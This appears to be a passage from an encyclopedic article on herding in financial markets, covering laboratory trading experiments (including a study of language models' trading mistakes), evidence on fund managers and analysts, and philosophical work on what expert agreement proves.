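Even the 12% may include little copying. Students in the moving-price sessions went against their own signals 10% of the time when purchases equalled sales, so that there was no crowd to follow. In further sessions, students saw the current price but not the earlier trades, and they went against their signals at least as often. However, they could have inferred the crowd's direction from the price.

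Moving prices also led to mistakes that the theory doesn't predict. When earlier trades favoured one side by at least two and a student's signal agreed, she traded against both 19% of the time. Nobody did this when the price was fixed. Trading this way can be sensible if earlier traders made mistakes, because the price then overstates what their trades revealed, but Cipriani and Guarino calculated that this justified it only when the price was already extreme. Unlike herds, which can push the price towards the wrong value, contrarians pull it back towards the middle. Final prices were on average 12 points away from where they would have been if everyone had followed their signals.

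Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider ran a similar test online with more than 6,000 people (*Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets: An Internet Experiment*, 2005). They too found that price movements prevented herding and that some people traded against the market.

In most of these sessions, the researchers set the price with a rule that treated each purchase as a sign of good news. People trading freely may learn less from one another. Shachat and Srinivasan (2011), in *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets*, had groups of eight students in Singapore make offers to each other over nine periods. Before every period except the first, one student privately received a signal that was right two-thirds of the time. Prices quickly settled around one figure, which differed between sessions and was unrelated to the value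 implied by the signals.

The students who received signals did not herd strongly. Some adjusted their holdings and made money, but prices did not reflect their signals because people with no new information were also trading. Giving each signal to two of the eight traders made no difference, and prices began to reflect it only when four received it. Stable prices can therefore look like agreement about a share's value even when they barely reflect the traders' information.

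### Professionals and language models

Cipriani and Guarino (2009, *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals*) had 32 employees of financial institutions in London trade a share. Before learning their signal, the traders had to say what they would do if it was good and what they would do if it was bad, so the researchers could see directly whether the signal made any difference. In one version, everyone knew that something had changed the share's value. In the other, the price moved slowly, as if the market maker thought there was only a 15% chance of such a change, so herding was sometimes profitable.

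In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated this experiment with four language models, all released by early 2025. Each model received the instructions, the current price, the earlier trades and a record of its own previous choices. The table combines their results with a breakdown of the professionals' choices from Hansen and Lee (2026), a later presentation of the work. In most of the remaining decisions, a trader would have acted on only one of the two signals or not traded at all.

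| | Followed own signal | Herded | Traded against the crowd whatever the signal | Herding would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, change certain | 46% | 5% | 9% | 0% |
| Models, change certain | 61% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Professionals, change uncertain | 51% | 6% | 2% | 40% |
| Models, change uncertain | 97% | 0% | 0% | 37% |

The professionals herded slightly more when it could be profitable, but they took only about a tenth of their profitable opportunities to herd. This resembles the urn experiments, in which people relied too much on their own signals.

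The professionals scored lower than the students of 2005, who acted as the theory recommends in 65% of decisions with moving prices. This is little evidence about whether financial experience helps, because the professionals had to give the right answer for both signals. Someone who answers each question correctly 65% of the time will get both right only 42% of the time, if mistakes on the two are independent.

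The models' lack of herding was not a sign of skill. In the uncertain version, following one's own signal was often the less profitable choice, although Hansen and Lee call it rational. The models' explanations show that most of them ignored the earlier trades. They usually valued the share at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded yet. In one case, when the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the share at 30 if its signal was bad and chose to sell. The correct value was 83, so it should have bought.

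The same mistake explains the models' contrarian trades. When heavy selling had driven the price down to 16, some models still valued the share at 30 after a bad signal and bought it. In another test, where the prompt specified when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the uncertain version, and their average payoff rose from about 4 units of the experiment's currency to 15. Newer models may well take earlier trades into account without such help.

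Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could make price bubbles less common by reducing herding. But investors who use the same model may trade alike without following one another. Copies of Meta's Llama 3 followed their signals in at least 98% of decisions, so two copies with the same signal nearly always made the same trade. Copies of a model can also share mistakes. When the researchers used red for a good signal and green for a bad one, every copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold on good news and bought on bad news.

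### Measuring clustering among fund managers

Outside the laboratory, researchers can see what fund managers trade but not what they privately know. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Impact of Institutional Trading on Stock Prices*, devised what became the standard measure of clustering. For each share and quarter, they calculated what proportion of the managers who changed their holdings had bought. They took the absolute difference between this and the usual proportion of buyers across all shares, then subtracted the average difference that would arise by chance if managers acted independently.

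If 8 of 10 managers buy a share when half normally would, the gap is 0.30. If ten managers decided by tossing coins, the gap would average 0.123, so the measure is 0.30 − 0.123, or 0.177.

Across 769 American tax-exempt funds, mostly pension funds, the measure averaged only 0.027 between 1985 and 1989. This is usually taken to mean that if half the managers would normally be buying, about 52.7% were trading in the same direction. The measure was higher, at 0.061, for the smallest fifth of companies. Wermers (1999), in *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices*, found an average of 0.034 for American mutual funds from 1975 to 1994, and also found more clustering in small companies.

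These averages can make clustering look weaker than it is. Suppose half of all shares have good news and half have bad news. Ten managers trade each share, and each independently has a 60% probability of trading in the direction of the news. The measure then averages only 0.024. With so few managers, chance alone produces large gaps, and subtracting them removes most of the effect of the news.

Nobody in this example pays attention to anyone else, yet the result is close to what Lakonishok and colleagues found. The measure therefore can't distinguish copying from a shared response to news. Managers may also make the same trades because they follow the same index or savers have sent them all new money. The measure also makes sense only for some of the investors in a market, since every share one investor buys is sold by another.

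Wermers found that shares funds had bought in herds did about 4% better over the next six months than shares they had sold in herds. This suggests that the funds were acting on good information, since the shares they bought should have done worse if the funds had simply been copying one another into overpriced shares. It doesn't show whether each fund found that information itself or most copied the few that did.

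### Estimating herding from the order of trades

Cipriani and Guarino (2014), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, used the order of trades to make up for not observing traders' private information. If informed traders' signals were always right, they could ignore earlier trades, and only the daily numbers of purchases and sales would matter. If signals can be wrong, earlier trades may influence later ones, so the order matters too. Cipriani and Guarino fitted a model based on Avery and Zemsky's to a year of trading in Ashland Inc., a company listed in New York, and strongly rejected the hypothesis that signals were always right.

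In an earlier version, Cipriani and Guarino (2012) estimated that events changed Ashland's value on 28% of trading days in 1995. On those days, about 42% of traders had private information, which was wrong 39% of the time. On average, 2% of informed traders with bad news would have bought anyway, and 4% of those with good news would have sold. These proportions varied widely from day to day, and the proportion of herd sellers reached 29% on one day. Herding moved the price away from what it would otherwise have been by an average of 4% of the share's expected value.

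Spells of herding typically lasted about 25 minutes. Episodes this short could easily go undetected in Lakonishok and colleagues' quarterly figures, especially if a herd of buyers and a herd of sellers formed on the same day. Cipriani and Guarino report in an appendix that conditions for herd buying or herd selling also existed in seven other companies, between 15% and 27% of the time, compared with 30% and 37% for Ashland.

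These estimates show how often rational traders would have herded if the model is correct, since nobody observed the traders ignoring their signals. Professionals in the laboratory passed up about nine in ten profitable chances to herd. If traders in Ashland stock were equally reluctant, the true figures would be lower. But the model leaves out people who follow the crowd to protect their reputations, so it could miss some herding.

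In the model, traders with the weakest signals herd first, while those with stronger signals keep trading on what they know. But even the strongest signals about Ashland were only about as informative as a signal that is right 73% of the time, so a long enough run of trades could outweigh any trader's information. The order in which traders herd is an assumption of the model, and researchers cannot test it with the trading records, which do not identify who made each trade.

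## Whether better analysts and fund managers herd, since 1999

Unlike most trading records, mutual funds' disclosures and analysts' forecasts show who made each choice. Researchers can therefore compare the careers and results of people who stay close to the crowd with those of people who don't.

### Careers and conventional choices

Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 people who each ran an American share fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a departure as a job loss if the manager then disappeared from the fund industry or moved to a smaller fund. They also measured how far each fund's mix of industries was from the average for its type. The table shows how much a mix one standard deviation further from the average added to a manager's chance of losing the job within a year, compared with managers who performed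 equally well.

| | Fund trailed the market | Fund beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| Manager aged 35 | 4.5 percentage points | 2.0 percentage points |
| Manager aged 45 | 2.7 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |

Only the increases for managers who trailed the market were statistically significant. But success doesn't always protect a bold manager. Fidelity's Magellan fund, run by Jeff Vinik, beat 80% of growth funds in 1995. Vinik left Fidelity in 1996, after the press had criticised him for concentrating on technology shares in 1995 and then moving into cash and bonds.

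Managers under 45 also had more to lose from bad results than to gain from good ones. Chevalier and Ellison estimate that trailing the market by 5 percentage points, after adjusting for risk, raised their chance of losing the job by about 8.6 points, while beating it by 5 lowered that chance by only 1.6. A gamble equally likely to produce either result would therefore raise the chance of losing the job by 3.5 points on average. This gave these managers a reason to hold something close to the whole market, which is different from copying other managers if those managers are gambling too.

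Younger managers made more conventional choices. A manager ten years younger than average had an industry mix about 11% closer to the norm. But age doesn't measure skill, and Chevalier and Ellison mention some weak evidence that younger managers got better results than older ones. If so, their caution probably came more from insecure jobs than from poor judgment.

Analysts at brokerage firms, who forecast companies' earnings, face similar pressure. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, which are far from the average of current forecasts (the consensus), even when the forecasts were equally accurate. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the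 consensus, published later and revised more often. Publishing later gives an analyst more chance to see what others think, but also more time to collect her own evidence.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to better jobs. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell. Being too optimistic may therefore be less risky for a young analyst's career than being too pessimistic.

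### Who makes bold forecasts

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified a forecast as bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both, and as herding otherwise. Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate in the past, had more experience or worked for larger brokerages, and less likely if they covered many industries. Bold forecasts were also more accurate than herding forecasts.

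The labels "herding" and "bold" are unreliable, which weakens this evidence that better analysts herd less. Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $2.00 a share, and an analyst's previous forecast was $1.90. If she estimates $1.95 from new evidence and publishes that, Clement and Tse's rule classifies her forecast as herding, although she has copied nobody. If her evidence points to $2.30 but she publishes $2.10 because she is afraid to stand out, the rule classifies her forecast as bold.

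Accurate analysts could also make bolder forecasts even if everyone published what they believed, because someone with better evidence should give it more weight and so move further from the consensus. Bolder forecasts from accurate analysts therefore support the idea that skilled people rely less on others, but they don't show that weaker analysts are suppressing what they know.

### A test that allows for shared information

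Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test that doesn't depend on how close together forecasts are. If an analyst publishes her best estimate, it should be too high about as often as it is too low, whether it is above or below the consensus.

If the consensus forecast is $2.00 and an analyst's evidence points to $2.20, a forecast of $2.20 is as likely to be too high as too low. If she lowers it to $2.10 to stay near the consensus, it will be too low more than half the time. If she exaggerates and raises it to $2.30, it will be too high more than half the time.

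Researchers using the test calculate the share of above-consensus forecasts that were too high and the share of below-consensus forecasts that were too low, then average the two. An average below 50% indicates herding, and one above 50% indicates anti-herding.

Shared information doesn't affect the result. Twenty analysts who read the same company report may all forecast $2.20, but if they are honest, each forecast still has an even chance of being too high. Shocks that hit every company also cancel out. An unexpected recession might make 70% of the forecasts above the consensus too high, but then only 30% of those below it would be too low, and the average would still be 50%. General optimism among analysts cancels out in the same way.

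Bernhardt and colleagues found that American analysts anti-herded, publishing forecasts further from the consensus than their own evidence justified. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, applied the test to German forecasts from 1994 to 2005 and got a figure of about 60%. Analysts exaggerated more when more of them followed the same company, which is consistent with Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model. They anti-herded even when forecasting young technology companies' earnings during the internet bubble, when many people accused them of following one another.

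In the German data, herding was not related to an analyst's experience or the size of her brokerage, but analysts who covered more companies or industries leaned more towards the consensus. So the link with experience that Clement and Tse found may depend on their definition of boldness, or it may not hold in Germany.

The test can detect analysts who hide their beliefs to fit in, but not those who change their beliefs because of what others publish. If an analyst reads her colleagues' forecasts and sincerely raises her own from $2.10 to $2.20, she has herded, because she responded to what others chose. But the new forecast is still her honest best estimate, with an even chance of being too high, so the test would not detect her herding. An overconfident analyst would also appear to be exaggerating on purpose.

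An experiment can detect copying that this test misses. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* reports randomised experiments on Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' earnings. About a third of the 1,773 users in the study were financial analysts. Seeing other people's forecasts made users' individual forecasts more accurate but their average less accurate.

Herding can make individual forecasts more accurate while making their average less accurate. Suppose ten people make independent forecasts, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 cents. The average of the ten has a typical error of about 3 cents. If the other nine each move halfway towards the first person's forecast, their typical errors fall to about 7 cents. But the typical error of the average rises to nearly 6 cents, because the first person's error now affects every forecast.

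Other studies report more herding among forecasters. Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, found strong herding in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1987 and 2004, and found that forecasts made a year ahead were about as good as assuming that earnings would not change. Analysts who are all surprised by the same events can make similar, inaccurate forecasts without copying one another. Huang, Krishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Who Herds?*, estimated that more than 60% of analysts herd towards the consensus, which contradicts Bernhardt and colleagues. The estimate comes from a statistical model of how analysts imitate one another and may be sensitive to that model's assumptions.

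*Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* applies another model to economists surveyed by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It estimates that they put about 19% of their effort into making forecasts similar to one another's. Herding rose from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply during the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019.

Analysts may also behave differently when they recommend buying or selling a share. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices moved more after new recommendations that went away from the consensus than after those that went towards it. They took this as a sign that investors know analysts herd, and so pay more attention to those who break away. Analysts at larger brokerages herded more in their recommendations, whereas Clement and Tse had found that they made bolder earnings forecasts. One possible reason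 is that forecasts can be checked against the earnings a company later announces, while it's harder to tell whether a recommendation was right.

### Funds that follow the crowd

Jiang and Verardo made the most direct attempt to relate herding to skill. They studied 2,255 actively managed American share funds between 1990 and 2009. They measured how closely each fund's trades matched the trades large institutions had made in the previous quarter, instead of using the usual measure of clustering among fund managers, which doesn't show which funds lead and which follow.

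For every fund and quarter, Jiang and Verardo ran a regression across the shares in the fund's portfolio to estimate how closely its trades matched institutions' earlier trades. If institutions increased their stake in company X during the winter and reduced their stake in company Y, a fund that bought more X and sold some Y in the spring was moving with the earlier crowd, and one that did the reverse was moving against it. The regression controlled for each share's recent return, the size of the company and the share's price relative to the company's accounting value, because two investors who both liked small companies or recent winners could otherwise seem to be following each other.

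The regression slope is positive if the fund tended to follow the crowd and negative if it tended to go the other way. Jiang and Verardo averaged the slopes over the fund's life so far, giving the latest a weight of 1, the one before it 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on. A fund with only three quarterly slopes of 0.12, zero and 0.06, latest first, would score 0.076.

Most funds followed the crowd's earlier trades only weakly, and the average score was 0.02. The tenth of funds that herded most averaged 0.15, but even a slope of that size means that the crowd's earlier trades explain only about 2% of the variation in a fund's trading.

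Jiang and Verardo ranked the funds every quarter and recorded their performance in the next. The table shows average monthly results for three of the ten groups. The last two rows compare each group with investments that had similar exposure to the overall market, small companies, cheap shares and recent winners.

| | Most anti-herding tenth | Fifth of the ten groups | Most herding tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
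| Herding score | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Return after fees | 0.84% | 0.78% | 0.65% |
| Return against similar investments, after fees | 0.01% | −0.05% | −0.14% |
| Return against similar investments, before fees | 0.12% | 0.05% | −0.03% |

The difference in returns between the two extremes was 0.19 percentage points a month, or 2.28 a year. Before fees, the anti-herding funds beat similar investments by about 1.4% a year, while the herding funds roughly matched them. So the herding managers seem to have picked roughly average shares, which did not earn enough extra to cover their fees.

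In a regression using risk-adjusted returns, a strongly herding fund earned 1.3% a year less than a strongly anti-herding one. The gap shrank only slightly when Jiang and Verardo controlled for each fund's size, age, fees, trading activity, cash flows and past performance. The difference in raw returns averaged 0.15 percentage points a month over the first year after the ranking and 0.10 a month over two years, which suggests that most of the two-year difference arose in the first year.

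Earlier work with simpler measures gave mixed results. Jiang and Verardo cite a 1995 study of 274 funds in which Grinblatt, Titman and Wermers found a link between herding and performance that disappeared once they controlled for the funds' tendency to buy recent winners. They also cite a 2015 study by Wei, Wermers and Yao, which found that funds that traded against the herd did better than others. Jiang and Verardo's own score based on the usual measure of clustering didn't predict performance. Neither did their score for following only the most successful funds, so copying those funds seems neither to have helped nor to have hurt.

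### Does herding reveal low skill?

Jiang and Verardo concluded that herding reveals a lack of skill. Price pressure could also explain their results. If a crowd of buyers pushes a share above its true value, late buyers lose when the price falls back, however well they understand the company. Brown, Wei and Wermers (2014), in *Analyst Recommendations, Mutual Fund Herding, and Overreaction in Stock Prices*, found this kind of reversal after American funds' trades between 1994 and 2006. Funds tended to sell together when analysts downgraded a share. The shares they sold most heavily did worse than similar ones at first, but better later.

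To test for price pressure, Jiang and Verardo looked at the third of shares in which institutions' total ownership had changed least in the previous quarter. Among these, the shares that anti-herding funds favoured most outperformed those that herding funds favoured most by 0.38 percentage points a month, after adjusting for risk. They also found that institutions' trades did not lead to price reversals over the periods in which they measured funds' performance. Losses from joining an earlier crowd therefore can't easily explain the gap.

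This doesn't rule out price pressure from institutions that bought later. Jiang and Verardo chose shares that institutions had not traded much in the previous quarter, but institutions could still have bought them afterwards. In a separate test, anti-herding funds' trades predicted the trades of institutions as a whole over the next quarter and the next year, while herding funds' trades did not. Anti-herding managers may have learned about companies sooner than everyone else, or they may have earned part of their profit because other investors copied them and pushed prices up. A reversal of the anti-herding funds' advantage within two years would have supported the second explanation, but the advantage lasted.

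These results also complicate the meaning of anti-herding, because a skilled manager could choose the same shares as other institutions and still look like an anti-herder if she buys them first. For example, she might buy a share in the winter, before other institutions buy it in the spring, and sell it in the summer after the price has risen. Her sale lowers her herding score because it goes against their spring purchases, even though she and they had agreed that the share was worth buying.

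When institutions bought a share heavily in one quarter, they tended to reduce their ownership of it in the next. A fund that went against the previous quarter's buying by selling may therefore have been selling alongside other institutions.

At the other extreme, some funds that look like imitators may just be slow. Suppose a company launches a good product. The quickest managers buy its shares in the spring, and another manager independently reaches the same conclusion from the same public reports and buys in the summer. Her score will rise because her trades match theirs a quarter later. This would be spurious herding, but it would still be a sign of lower skill, because she takes longer to work out what the news means.

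The controls remove some of this shared information, but they can't cover everything that managers read or hear at the same time. In one version, Jiang and Verardo also adjusted institutions' trades for industry, how easily each share could be bought and sold, recent changes in analysts' earnings forecasts and several other characteristics. The gap was still 0.16 percentage points a month. A fund that spreads a large purchase over several months can seem to follow a crowd it was already part of. When they allowed for this by including each fund's own trades in the previous quarter, the gap was 0.17 points.

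Funds' performance over the previous three years was not significantly related to how much they herded, although herding funds might be expected to have worse records if their managers are less skilled. This is only weak evidence against Jiang and Verardo's interpretation, because past performance is such a noisy measure of skill that it barely predicted future performance. Other findings fit their interpretation better. Herding funds held portfolios closer to their benchmark indexes and relied more on analysts' published recommendations. The performance gap also widened when returns varied more from share to share, which is when skill in choosing shares should be most valuable.

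Career concerns could also make able managers herd. Among funds with a single manager, Jiang and Verardo estimated that an inexperienced manager had a 7.4% chance of losing her job in a given quarter if she was strongly anti-herding, and 5.1% if she was strongly herding. For experienced managers, the figures were 4.4% and 4.0%. Inexperienced managers did herd more, so a high herding score may partly reflect fear of dismissal. Investors didn't significantly move their money away from herding funds, so these managers had little reason to worry that herding would lose them clients.

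Jiang and Verardo report that herding was a stronger sign of poor performance among inexperienced managers, but the evidence depends on how experience is defined. They divided managers into three groups by time in the industry, and separately by time at their current fund. Among managers newest to their fund, the quarter of funds that herded most trailed the quarter that traded most against the herd by 0.22 percentage points a month after adjusting for risk. Among the longest-serving, the gap was 0.04 points, and the difference between the two gaps was statistically significant. When managers were grouped by time in the industry, the gaps were 0.18 and 0.10 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

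Even if herding funds do have less skilled managers, those managers might do no better by relying on their own judgment. Someone with poor evidence can benefit from following people with better evidence, and the funds that herded most earned about as much as similar investments before fees. Jiang and Verardo found that funds that followed the crowd did worse than funds that didn't. But to find out whether following was a mistake, researchers would need to know how the same managers would have performed without seeing what others had bought.

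## What agreement among experts is evidence of, since 2001

A saver who hears that most fund managers like a share seldom knows how each of them formed that view. Philosophers have asked how far agreement among competent people should change an outsider's mind. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic mathematical answer in 1785, for a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of them right. If the members vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger group is more likely to choose correctly, and a huge one is almost certain to. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 101.

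If an expert who is right 90% of the time decides by majority vote with two novices who are each right 60% of the time, and all three judge independently, the group is right only 79% of the time.

A secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another, but it doesn't guarantee that they are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other things that can mislead many voters at once, such as the same witness reports, the same training or a hot, noisy room. Suppose the evidence is sound in 90% of cases, and each voter is then right 70% of the time. In the other 10% the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right only 30% of the time. A single voter is right 66% of the time overall. The majority of an enormous crowd is right when the evidence is sound and wrong when it is misleading, so it is right at most 90% of the time. This limit applies even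 though no voter copies another and the correlation between one voter's being right and another's is only 0.06.

Considering the misleading cases separately from the others restores independence, but Condorcet's other condition then fails because most voters are wrong in the misleading cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

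### Goldman's guru

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what a novice should do when two experts disagree and most of their colleagues side with one of them. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Because the followers hold the same opinions as the guru, they are exactly as reliable as he is, but Goldman argued that their agreement gives the novice no further reason to believe the guru.

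His argument uses Bayes' rule, by which a second person's agreement multiplies the odds that the guru is right by the probability that she would agree if he is right, divided by the probability that she would agree if he is wrong. A blind follower would agree either way, so her agreement leaves the odds unchanged. An independent judge with a precision of 2/3 is twice as likely to agree if he is right, so her agreement doubles them. If the guru's precision is also 2/3, a novice who starts at even odds should move to 2 to 1 after hearing from him and four blind followers, but to 32 to 1 after hearing from five independent judges who agree.

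Someone who repeats the guru's opinion only 40% of the time still adds no evidence if she is just as likely to repeat it when he is wrong as when he is right. Even rational choices within an information cascade add no evidence, since they also multiply the odds by 1.

A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Three independent judges who are each right with probability 2/3 outweigh an equally reliable guru and a hundred followers who copy him by 4 to 1. Goldman, for example, would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

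### Followers who choose whom to trust

In *When experts disagree* (2006), Coady replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt describe Coady's example of people who believe a weather forecaster because they know her track record. These people can be good judges of forecasters even if they cannot forecast the weather themselves.

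Suppose you think a forecaster is equally likely to be a good one who is right 90% of the time or a fraud who guesses. Rain and sunshine seem equally likely until she predicts rain. Averaged over the two possibilities, she is right 70% of the time, so the odds on rain become 7 to 3. You then meet a man who has checked her record and believes her. If people like him believe 80% of good forecasters but only 20% of frauds, his trust raises the probability that she is good to 80%. The odds on rain nearly double, to about 4.6 to 1, even though he has no evidence of his own about the weather.

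Coady refutes the idea that outsiders can ignore everyone who merely defers. But the example fits Goldman's formula, because as far as you know this man is about twice as likely to agree with the forecaster when she is right as when she is wrong. A thousand more followers could not raise the odds that she is right above 9 to 1, because they can show at most that she is a good forecaster. Agreement from a second good forecaster, working independently, would raise the odds to 81 to 1. The followers must also have looked into her record separately. If most of them trusted her because she already had a large following, their number is weak evidence about her record.

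Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, adds that the follower's favourable judgment of the source provides the evidence, not his agreement with her. If you already know that the follower has vetted a forecaster and always believes her, you learn nothing more when he tells you that he expects rain too.

### Followers who would have objected

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a belief can add support for a claim even if it is based entirely on someone else's belief. In Barnett's account, she distinguishes followers who parrot a source from followers who think about whether it is reliable, watch for contrary evidence and compare what it tells them with what they already believe. She agrees that followers who parrot add nothing, but doesn't count them as the equals of the people they copy, because they don't form their beliefs rationally.

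A copied answer can be useful evidence if the copier checks it. Barnett imagines a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer but has a 50% chance of noticing and correcting a mistake. If he never changes a right answer, he always agrees with Beth when she is right and agrees half the time when she is wrong. His agreement therefore doubles the odds that she is right, as would agreement from an independent judge with a precision of 2/3. Agreement from a more careless checker, who notices one mistake in ten, multiplies the odds by only 1.11. About seven such checkers would match the independent judge, provided that they don't all miss the same mistakes.

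The same test works for persuasion. If Beth gives Chad an argument, and he would accept 90% of good arguments but 60% of bad ones, his agreement raises the odds that the argument is good by a factor of 1.5. If she is so charismatic that he would accept anything, his agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

Lackey is right that agreement from followers counts as evidence if they would have objected to an error. Goldman had also allowed for this, writing that a second expert's agreement counts if she listens to the first one's reasons, considers objections that he overlooked and finds answers to them. But Lackey goes too far in treating careful thought as enough to make agreement count. Barnett points out that if a follower always double-checks but never changes an answer, an outsider who knows this gains nothing from his agreement.

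### Agreement without copying

People who have never met can also count as a single source of evidence if they use the same method. Barnett describes millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one woman, Dawn, who tells it from its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, an outsider should think the two answers equally likely, because more people using the same method add no information about the chicken.

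An outsider can therefore learn as little from spurious herding as from copying. Each person still uses what she knows, but if everyone knows the same thing, the outsider learns nothing more after the first person's choice.

A person can also become more accurate by copying others without adding any new information. Someone who adopts the majority answer of three friends, each independently right two-thirds of the time, will be right 74% of the time. She is the best of the four to ask if you can ask only one, but her answer adds nothing if you already know her friends' answers. An outsider can easily make the mistake of treating a top performer's choice as new evidence, when the performer may have reached the top by combining other people's opinions well.

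Agreement can also be stronger evidence than it would be if people made mistakes independently. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six, but have such different strengths that they never make the same mistake. They agree two-thirds of the time, and whenever they agree, they are right. If their mistakes were independent, they would be right 25 out of 26 times when they agreed.

### How many opinions a crowd is worth

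Overlap among experts reduces the accuracy gained by averaging their numerical estimates. If n experts' errors have a pairwise correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. If each expert's error has variance v, the average of m independent experts has an error variance of v/m, while the average of n experts with correlated errors has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

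| Correlation between errors | Two experts | Ten experts | A hundred experts | Unlimited experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, a hundred experts provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and adding an eleventh expert to a group of ten adds only 0.05 of an independent opinion. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits more generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low".

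The formula applies to a simple average of the experts' estimates. It assumes that the experts are equally accurate, that every pair's errors have the same correlation, and that nobody's estimates are consistently too high or too low. Treating the result as a measure of all the information in the estimates also requires assuming that the errors jointly follow a normal distribution, which Clemen and Winkler thought would often be a reasonable approximation.

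The formula can mislead when correlations are unequal. If 90 of the hundred experts repeat one person's estimate and the other ten work independently, the average correlation is about 0.81 and the formula gives 1.2 independent opinions. That figure is correct for a plain average, which the 90 dominate. But an outsider who knows who copied whom can count the 90 as one and average 11 independent estimates.

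Agreement is weaker evidence when people's errors are correlated. Similar answers don't show that errors are correlated, since accurate people give similar answers by being close to the truth. But skill can raise the correlation between errors without any copying. Suppose everyone in a field shares an error with a variance of 1, because they all use the same data, and each person also has an independent personal error. If the personal errors have a variance of 9 among novices and 1 among experts, the correlation between two people's errors is 0.1 for novices and 0.5 for experts. A hundred novices then provide about as much information as 9.2 independent novices, and a hundred experts about as much as 2 independent experts.

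The experts are still more accurate, with an error variance of 2 for one expert and 10 for one novice. But averaging a hundred people's estimates brings both groups close to the shared variance of 1 (1.01 for the experts and 1.09 for the novices). After hearing from two or three experts, an outsider would probably learn more from someone who uses different data than from another 97 of their colleagues.

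### When deferring helps one person and harms the group

Deferring to a more accurate colleague can be rational for an individual but bad for the group. Suppose that on a panel of 11 doctors, the most senior is right 80% of the time and each of the others 70%. A junior doctor who must decide alone how to treat a patient, and can hear only the senior doctor's opinion, should adopt it because it is more likely to be right than her own. But if all ten juniors adopt it before the panel votes, the panel is right 80% of the time, compared with 93% if all 11 doctors vote on their own evidence and their errors are independent.

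Deference does this damage only when other people will use the opinions. If each junior doctor treats her own patients and nobody learns from her choices, deferring helps her patients and harms nobody. Even on a panel, she can tell her colleagues what her own evidence suggests and still treat the patient according to everything she has heard.

Norway and Sweden often appoint expert committees to advise on policy, and their reports tend to present a consensus. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, notes that a consensus report has more influence, which can put pressure on members to agree. This pressure makes their unanimity weaker evidence for their conclusions.

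Wright also criticises a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement is more reliable when experts decide more autonomously. The proof assumes that a panel whose members influence one another is as likely as an independent panel to agree on a true claim, so any extra agreement must be on false ones. Wright objects that dependence alone does not imply this. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and an independent panel endorses it unanimously 30% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. The panel's endorsement then makes the odds 3 to 1 that the claim is true. If influence among members raises the rate for false claims to 20% and leaves the rate for true ones at 30%, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1. But if it raises the rate for true claims to 40% and leaves the rate for false ones at 10%, the odds rise to 4 to 1.

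The extra agreement could well be on true claims if the experts exchange reasons rather than just conclusions. One expert may know a fact that rules out an alternative another was considering. Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, because experts who judge for themselves apply more of their different skills to a hypothesis and are less likely to accept a false one together. Autonomy would help ten identical experts little, since their separate judgments would be like checking the same evidence ten times.

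Discussion therefore improves each opinion but makes the number of opinions matter less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who share their sources each have more to draw on, but their judgments then rest on more similar grounds. After a thorough discussion, an outsider might do better to treat a unanimous panel as one very well-informed judge than as a dozen separate ones.

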